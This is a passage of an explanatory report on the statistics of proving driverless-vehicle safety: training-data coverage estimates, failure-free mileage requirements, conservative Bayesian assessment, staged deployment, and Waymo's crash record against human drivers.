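Developers can also calculate how much data they would need to include a category of a given rarity. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a person who buys packets until their set of coupons is complete.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied it to drone recordings of German highways in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. Each scenario lasts three seconds and includes one target vehicle and up to eight others around it. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 scenarios into a catalogue, and made three catalogues of different sizes. They added one imaginary category with a chosen probability to each catalogue. They then simulated drawing scenarios at random until every category had come up, and recorded how many draws were enough in 95% of the simulations.

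| Probability of the imaginary category | Draws needed with 64 categories | With 128 categories | With 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Their own 9,841 scenarios would be enough in only one of these nine cases, with the coarsest catalogue and the most common imaginary category.

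Most of the table follows from the fact that an event with probability p has a 95% chance of occurring within about 3/p draws. A category with probability 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 draws, however many other categories there are. In the top row, the imaginary category needs only about 3,000 draws, so the rarest real categories determine the result. A category with a single scenario among the 9,841 would need about 29,500 draws, so the jump between 64 and 128 categories probably comes from one or more nearly empty categories in the larger catalogue.

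Roßberg and colleagues point out that this contradicts earlier work, which had found that the number of categories made no difference. They call their figures approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations, far fewer than their own precision formula required. They also have no reliable way to choose the number of categories. A catalogue with fewer categories needs less data, but it may group scenarios that have little in common.

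The method also tests for only one missing category at a time. If there were 1,000 unknown categories, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 300,000 random scenarios would still miss about 50 of them.

For safety purposes, two situations belong in the same category if a system that has learned to handle one can also handle the other. This is hard to judge from a description of the scene. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so a catalogue based on objects would put them in the same category. But in the first, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, while in the second it has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. Conversely, an engineer might separate red coats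 from blue ones when the network treats them alike.

### Two fleets after a billion miles

Good–Turing can still show whether finding and fixing problems on the road will ever make a fleet much safer. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both fleets drive a billion test miles, and their engineers fix every kind of surprise they find.

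| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected occurrences of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds found | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Surprise rate after the fixes | Almost zero | One per 1.01 million miles |

The second team has fixed ten times as many problems as the first, but its fleet has gone only from one surprise per 1.00 million miles to one per 1.01 million. Another billion miles would find about 1% of the remaining problems. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles, even if every fix worked and caused no new problems. Koopman's fleet has a heavy tail, which means that much of the risk comes from very many kinds of event, each extremely rare.

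Before the fixes, the two fleets have the same number of surprises, so their failure rates look identical. They differ in how many of those surprises are singletons, meaning kinds that have occurred only once. About 990 of the second team's 1,000 surprises are singletons, so it should expect about 99% of future surprises to be of a kind it has never seen. The first team has no singletons, so it can expect its fixes to work. Either team could do this calculation from its incident log alone.

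That requires the log to include every surprise. If the engineers notice a random tenth of the surprises, the second team will have about 100, nearly all of them singletons. It will still conclude correctly that almost all future surprises will be of new kinds, but it will underestimate the number of surprises per mile tenfold. The problem is worse if some kinds of surprise never enter the log. For example, a car that fails to detect a child and happens not to hit her may record an uneventful journey. The result also depends on how the team sorts the surprises. If it files all 990 singletons under "strange object in the road", it will have one large category and no singletons. That would be right only if a single fix dealt with all of them.

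Koopman made up the figures to show why the shape of the distribution matters, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world. In a later, more pessimistic essay, he thinks developers will probably not solve the problem through training in the foreseeable future, partly because so many of the cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. Companies with large fleets could test this on their own logs by checking whether the share of incidents that are of a new kind falls as the miles add up.

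### A random sample of a street that keeps changing

The Good–Turing estimate applies only to the source of the sample. Training data are rarely a random sample, because developers sensibly seek out rare cases and discard repetitive clips of empty road. Roßberg and colleagues, for instance, balanced their data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common. This helps a network learn to tell them apart, but the category frequencies no longer match those on the highway.

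A developer can get round this by comparing the training data with a random sample from use. If 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen moments on the road have no counterpart in the training set, then about 0.2% of use is missing from it. This method requires agreed categories and access to the training set, but no Good–Turing estimate. A certifier can't use it if the supplier keeps the training set secret. The certifier can still count singletons in a log of road use, but that would estimate what is missing from the log, not from the training data.

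Even a log of ordinary driving is less random than it seems, because consecutive clips resemble each other. If the shuttle spends a minute behind an odd new scooter, the log gains six ten-second clips of it. The scooter is no longer a singleton, so the estimate falls even though the shuttle encountered it only once. The motion-sensor data from two people had the same problem, since each five-second stretch overlapped the next by half. Engineers should therefore count separate encounters instead of clips.

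The sample also reflects only past conditions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, warns that any change in the surroundings or the software may invalidate earlier experience, and he thinks software updates may come weekly. In December 2025 a major power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked other cars. An outage like that is hard to capture in any random sample because it may not happen for years and then affects every car in the city at once.

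Some changes are predictable. Koopman's examples include Halloween, the first day of school and students running from their buses across a busy road just before lectures. An estimate based on a year of driving would account for these better than one based on a month, but neither would account for a kind of vehicle that does not exist yet.

### Seeing a situation is not the same as learning it

All these methods assume that a system has learned a category once it has enough examples, but Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests otherwise. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia did not stop properly for one. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo identified a software issue that could make its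 cars slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. The company updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

The incidents continued, and by January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen, none involving a collision. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo had met the district in December to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions, and that the company maintained its software had improved. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that NHTSA is questioning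 in this inquiry whether the 2025 recall was effective.

By then, stopped school buses were no longer missing from the training data. With two dozen incidents in one city, they would count as well covered under a threshold of five examples, so the missing mass would not include them. Missing mass is therefore at best a lower limit on the share of situations for which the training data are inadequate.

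Koopman suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large network handles everything from camera images to steering. Once such a network has learned an unwanted behavior, it may be very hard to work out which new data would remove it. He says this is speculation. He defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, and holds that any mistake without an equipment defect must involve one. Lack of training then explains every such mistake by definition, so no incident could count against that explanation.

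At least one of the Austin incidents had another cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better training might have made the query unnecessary.

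## How many failure-free miles would prove a safety level?

The shuttle's operator could test the finished vehicle instead of examining the training data. If the test trips are a random sample of the shuttle's trips in service, each kind of situation tends to come up as often in the test as it will in service, even if nobody has listed it. The failure rate in the test is therefore a fair estimate of the failure rate in service, whatever the training data contained. The certifier does not have to see the supplier's recordings or decide how many kinds of cyclist there are. A heavy tail makes no difference either, since Koopman's two imaginary fleets had the same failure rate before any fixes.

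Statistical testing is attractive mainly because the certifier doesn't need to know what the training data covered. However, the certifier still doesn't know whether the test miles represent future use. The other difficulty is the number of miles the test requires.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a fleet has a probability F of causing a death in any one mile. It gets through a mile without a death with probability R = 1 − F, and through n miles with probability Rⁿ, if F never changes and the miles are independent of each other. A dangerous fleet is therefore unlikely to complete a long test without a death. To show with confidence C that the rate is below F, testers choose n so that a fleet with rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of passing:

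Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/F at 95% confidence.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to the average driver's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that 275 million failure-free miles would be needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table shows the results for other thresholds.

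| Threshold | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles at 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver, reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |
| Average driver, reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Average driver, deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 75% fewer deaths | 0.27 | 1.1 billion | 50 years |
| 90% fewer deaths | 0.11 | 2.7 billion | 125 years |
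| Aviation's rate at 25 mph | 0.004 | 75 billion | 3,400 years |

Lower confidence requires fewer miles. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough to show that a system's fatality rate is no higher than the average driver's. At 99% confidence, it would take over 420 million.

The shuttle would have to drive three million kilometres without an injury collision to show that such collisions occur less than once per million kilometres. A single shuttle covering 150 km a day would need 55 years, and both the street and the software would change in that time.

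A test that allows no failures also rejects many good fleets. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet ten times as safe as the average driver has a 74% chance.

If deaths do occur, testers can use them to estimate the death rate, but a precise estimate requires many deaths. After x deaths, the relative margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, at the average driver's rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the 100 cars. A safer fleet would take even longer because it would have to drive further to cause the same number of deaths.

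### Do the test miles represent future use?

These figures are meaningful only if the test conditions resemble the conditions in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment. The same operating system, for example, may run well on one site's computers and badly on another's. They add that nobody knows how to describe the "stress" of an environment well enough to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

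Road tests can differ from service in easily overlooked ways. The shuttle's operator might suspend test runs in a storm but keep to the timetable once passengers depend on it. Test cars usually carry a trained person who takes over when a crash seems likely, so a mile without a crash may still contain a failure. The failure count then depends on how well developers estimate what the car would have done by itself.

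Koopman's warning about changes in the street and the software applies to test miles too. Strigini agreed on the safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025 that the formula is normally wrong to assume that the vehicle and its use stay the same, but argued that the calculation is still useful as a best case. If a company's mileage is too small to support its claim even when every mile counts as relevant, the claim is certainly too strong. But sufficient mileage does not prove the claim by itself, so a company that has driven 275 million miles still has to defend the assumptions.

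A partial remedy is to estimate the failure probability separately for each situation, such as a type of road in a type of weather, instead of using one figure for all mileage. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that does this and updates each estimate with new evidence. A certifier could then see that the shuttle has hardly any record in the rain. But each estimate rests on less evidence than a single overall figure would. If 10% of three million injury-free kilometres were driven in the wet, those 300,000 km support an upper bound no lower than one injury collision per 100,000 km in the wet. The method also gives no separate estimate for a situation that nobody has defined.

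### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Safety engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so the first failure would be expected after running one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies side by side for 114 years. Running the tests faster than real time would help only with slow systems, not with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

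They also considered whether reliability growth models could shorten the testing. These statistical models extrapolate the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

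Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test record of a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of failure-free hours should restart after each fix.

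Their own limit is simpler. Suppose an observer has no opinion at all about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. With one standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a shuttle that has gone 10,000 km without a collision has an even chance of going another 10,000 km without one. For a 95% chance, it would need a collision-free record 19 times as long as the distance ahead. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours, unless there is some other reason to trust the program.

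### Starting from what the assessor already believes

There is usually other evidence about whether a fleet is safe, and it affects what a successful test shows. A 95% confidence bound means that a fleet with a failure rate above the bound had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a fleet which passed has a 95% chance of being safe. For example, 100 new designs might each attempt 275 million miles without a death. If 10 are a hundred times safer than average drivers and 90 are very slightly worse than average, about 10 good designs and four or five bad ones would pass, so nearly a third of the fleets that passed would be worse than average. If 90 were good and 10 were bad, fewer than 1% would be.

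Bayesian inference takes these starting proportions into account. Before the test, the assessor states a "prior", which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and the test results then change those probabilities. But nobody has the evidence to state a complete prior, so statisticians often use a mathematically convenient curve. That does little harm when there is plenty of data, but in a test with no failures the choice of curve can determine the answer.

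Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. The assessor states only what the evidence can justify, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering target ε.
2. Infinitely many complete priors agree with that statement.
3. The method finds the prior that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is below the required bound p.

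For a test without failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates. The fleet has rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise it has a rate just above p. Any higher rate would be more dangerous, but it would also be more likely to have caused a death during the test. The assessor's confidence after n miles is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving gives n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε). Zhao and colleagues took the average driver's death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε. They report the mileage for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the mileage for other values.

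| Prior confidence that the fleet is 100 times safer than people | Death-free miles needed to show that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who gives even odds that the fleet is far safer than people needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who is 90% sure needs a quarter as many. In the last row, the assessor is already 95% sure that the fleet is far safer, and so needs no test to be 95% sure that it is slightly safer. The saving in miles comes from this prior confidence, which must be justified by other evidence. The method calculates how much the miles add to it.

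The method does prevent some exaggeration. No number of miles can justify a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. A death also greatly increases the mileage required. If a fleet completed its 69 million miles and then killed someone, the formula for one failure implies that it would need about 1.5 billion more to regain the same confidence. The increase is so large because the death changes which prior is worst. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines fail. The worst prior now places a fleet that met its target at that limit, where a death in the first hundred million miles would be extremely unlikely. Under that prior, the death is strong evidence that the fleet missed its target.

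### A new version or a new city

A company that has driven 69 million miles will want to update its software or move to another city. Zhao and colleagues ask how many of those miles still count after the change. The assessor needs a second belief, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. If φ is 100%, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. At 99%, it has to drive about 19 million death-free miles, which would take the 100 cars more than ten months. At 80%, it has to drive about 170 million.

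The last result is higher than the 69 million miles required for the first version because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in that version, but knows only that the second is probably no worse. In the worst case, the 20% doubt means that the old version was extremely safe and the new one falls just short of the bound. Miles on the old version cannot rule that out. With no old miles, the same formula would require about 194 million, so the old record reduces the requirement by only about a tenth.

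Driving the old version for longer can weaken the case for the new one. Beyond a certain point, the old version's excellent record suggests that it was much safer than anyone had claimed, which makes it easier for the new version to be less safe by comparison. An assessor with independent evidence about the new version, such as a repeat of the analysis that justified the first 90%, would avoid this problem.

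Koopman expects weekly software updates. At that rate, this arithmetic works only if the assessor is practically certain that most updates have made nothing worse. Such certainty is plausible after engineers rewrite an isolated piece of conventional code, but much harder to justify after they retrain a large network, because retraining can change the response to any scene.

### Where could 90% confidence come from?

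The most obvious source of prior confidence in a new system is a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. Eight successes in a row would justify 90%, but only if we knew that all eight systems had met their targets. If the target were to be 100 times safer than average drivers, showing this at 95% confidence would take 27.5 billion death-free miles for each fleet, or 220 billion for all eight. The ninth fleet would also have to be similar enough to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity between programs exists.

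Zhao and colleagues put more hope in a simple safety subsystem. A monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify it by established methods. This is the best available answer to unknown training coverage, because confidence in such a monitor does not depend on the training data. The shuttle might have a radar-triggered brake that stops it for any solid object, even one the camera network does not recognise. The brake would not help with a pothole or a police officer's hand signal, and stopping on a level crossing is itself dangerous.

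Multiplying the two failure probabilities would also be a mistake, because it assumes that the brake and the network fail independently. In experiments, programs written separately for the same task failed together more often than they would by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. A low, thin, dark object at night may be hard for both cameras and radar to detect.

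The training data can contribute very little, because estimates of missing mass are far too coarse for a target of about one death in nine billion miles, as in Zhao and colleagues' example. Simulation can strengthen the prior if it represents the road well enough, but showing that it does would require separate evidence.

In practice, the prior has to come from someone's judgement. Nuclear engineers have used formal methods for questioning experts and turning their answers into probabilities. These methods make the judgement open to inspection, but two careful panels could still arrive at priors of 60% and 90%. By the formula above, those priors require 235 million and 69 million failure-free miles. A certifier should therefore ask for the result across the whole range of priors that informed people would defend, and be wary of an argument that works only for the highest ones.

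Weaker claims need far fewer failure-free miles. For a farm or factory vehicle, Zhao and colleagues consider a target of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required bound of one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support that bound.

### When the log leaves out the type of failure

The calculation also depends on how much detail the operator records about each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets a planned manoeuvre go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can err by braking unnecessarily or by failing to brake when it should. A detailed log records which error occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

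With no failures, the two logs lead to identical results, but after one failure the results can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor with the coarse log needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to get back to 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type of error, and has evidence that neither type can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions, needs about 10 trillion. If the evidence sets a minimum rate only for the two types combined, no number of further correct decisions will restore that confidence.

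This happens because a good monitor might make almost only one type of error. For example, it might often be slightly too cautious but almost never miss a hazard. A single missed hazard would then be overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not a good one. The coarse log doesn't distinguish a missed hazard from a harmless false alarm, so an assessor who relies on it can take the worst possible prior and still be far too optimistic. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad repeat the detailed calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keep the lowest result.

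These scenarios are invented, and nobody has yet connected their rates per decision to deaths per mile. They also assume that the operator knows which decisions were errors. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking. But the practical lesson is easy to follow, since operators can record the type of each failure from the start.

Salako and Muhammad also examined the assumption that decisions are independent. Confidence grows steadily as failure-free decisions accumulate if the assessor trusts that assumption completely. With any doubt, it grows at first and then declines toward zero, because a very long run without failures may just mean that conditions have stayed easy, as they might for a shuttle that has never driven through a winter. This decline is a worst case, and an operator could counter it by showing that the run included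 many separate periods of difficult conditions.

### Expanding the fleet in stages

On the same mailing list, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly". He asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Such a fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. Strigini answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins, and 100,000 cars on public roads is mass operation. If nobody halted it, a fleet ten times as deadly as average drivers would kill about 30 people over those 275 million miles.

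As a compromise, companies commonly start with a small deployment and expand it as the safe miles add up. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a mathematical basis for this practice. It aims to show only that an accident is unlikely during the next limited period of operation, rather than to prove at the outset that a vehicle is as safe as a good human driver. If that period passes safely, the evidence supports a longer one.

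*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) provides a formula that makes the effect easy to calculate. The formula gives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. Suppose that each stage is as long as all the driving before it, and that a vehicle that met its target would almost never fail over such distances.

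| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets its target | Highest chance of a failure in the next stage, after no failures so far |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 3% |

When the assessor starts out 90% confident, the worst case is a vehicle that would average about 0.7 failures over the distance driven so far. A much worse vehicle would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably survive the next stage too. The 3% limit is the same whether the stage is 1,000 miles or 100 million. Over all stages together, the chance of any failure is at most about 10%, the assessor's original doubt.

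This is a better use of road miles than one enormous test, because a bad vehicle is likely to fail while the fleet is still small. But it does not reduce the need for prior confidence, because people on the first streets are exposed before there is any road record. With 10% prior confidence, the first row of the table, every doubling is more likely than not to end in a failure in the worst case, much as it would for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion.

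The limits also assume that the driving conditions and software stay the same from one stage to the next. Companies tend to expand into new cities, longer hours and worse weather, and they update the software along the way. If the shuttle's operator doubles the distance by running at night for the first time, the daylight record is little evidence that the night driving is safe.

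## What does the record of driverless fleets prove?

According to Waymo, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a fleet kills no more often than average drivers. The fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so it would have covered the remaining 3.7 million in less than a week.

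No other company has a comparable public record. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) point out that other companies publish little or no mileage and that no national rule requires them to. They found 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, that a person might have reported to the police. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from that number.

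### Fewer crashes and fewer injuries

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA under US law. It compares them with police records of crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Multiplying the human crash rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

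| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rates as exact. The intervals account for chance but not for a poor choice of comparison group.

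Luck cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. The third row is the least certain, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases as unknown until it has the report. Two additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles, published in a peer-reviewed journal, found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The reduction was 82% at both 170 million and 220 million miles.

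Teoh and colleagues used a different method. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents across all companies. Some were trivial, such as a parking gate arm touching a car. The three researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors or company name. They counted "maybe" as yes.

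For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60–75%. It would be 67% lower if the human rates were weighted by where Waymo drove.

Fourteen of the 64 crashes injured someone. That is 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have (68–89%). The severity of seven others was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

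The study is too small to support finer claims. It includes three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. The table's much better figure for cyclists is based on more miles, but outside researchers have not reproduced it in this study.

### Which human drivers?

The two analyses give very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.28. Waymo adds crashes that people never reported, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of area. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars pick up passengers.

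Waymo's comparison more closely matches the conditions its cars face, but it depends on a model of how risk varies across a city. The institute's is cruder but easier to check. The conclusion is the same with either. Waymo's rate across its five cities is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, counting every alleged injury. That is less than half the institute's rate of 1.51 for human drivers, even though the human rate includes only crashes that the police recorded.

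Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted ones. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, removing alcohol, distraction and fatigue would cut the human death rate by roughly half at most. If it also halved serious crashes, human drivers would have had about 29 of them over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had three, which is still 90% fewer.

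Robotaxis are newer than most cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

Empty cars also explain part of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside. Of these crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the 82% reduction would remain if every car had someone inside.

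### Can outsiders trust the company's numbers?

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upward. Critics may reject that correction because it applies a national estimate to particular cities. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's estimated reduction relative to human drivers falls from 82% to 74%.

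Waymo's side of the comparison relies on the company's own crash reports. Waymo argues that it must report every alleged injury, and that NHTSA can act against companies that don't. That requirement didn't stop Cruise from failing to fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but outsiders found out, and NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company. If Waymo's cars had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, the company would have to be hiding more than 800 of them, many involving other drivers with their own insurers and lawyers.

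The institute's study is only partly independent. Its researchers made their own judgements, but they relied on accounts that the companies had written and sometimes redacted, and on mileage figures that Waymo had supplied. To explain the whole 68%, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage about threefold. An error that large is unlikely, but a regulator could rule out smaller ones by requiring all operators to report their mileage, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

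They also warn that their method will not last, because three people cannot keep reading every crash report as fleets grow. It took them until July 2026 to publish results for driving in 2024.

### The fatality case

Waymo's data page has no separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crashes would be among its three crashes with serious injury or death, so there have probably been at most three, though cases that Waymo still lists as unknown could raise that number.

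The expected number depends on the human rate used. At the national rate for 2025, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles of human driving. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving. At that rate, a human-driven fleet covering the same 271.3 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes.

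The higher figure counts each car involved in a fatal crash, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts twice. Waymo's count also includes any crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, which makes the higher figure the better comparison in this respect. But that figure is probably too high, because it includes many fast roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

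The table gives the chance that a fleet no better than human drivers would have had so few fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes observed | Chance if three were expected | Chance if six were expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 43% | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 15% |

With no fatal crashes, the evidence that Waymo is safer than average drivers would be borderline if compared with the lower human fatal crash rate and strong if compared with the higher one. With two or three, luck could still reasonably explain Waymo's record. A single death would also increase the required distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

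Serious injuries offer indirect evidence about deaths, since hard impacts cause both. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes will probably kill fewer people too, but this inference depends on the kinds of crash the fleet has, and rare failures could make it wrong. A car might avoid nearly every collision yet fail to brake at all in some unfamiliar situation. Even a favourable result on deaths would show only that the fleet's death rate is lower than the average driver's. Showing a 75% reduction would still take more than a billion miles without a death.

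### New software and new cities

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. As a result, a bad update changes the combined figure slowly. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If their injury crash rate had doubled during those three months, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

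Results for individual cities have a similar problem. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. In the institute's study, the crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes.

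Waymo has since opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where it has no published record (Waymo, October 2026). Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively little, and none of the five cities it covers gets much snow.

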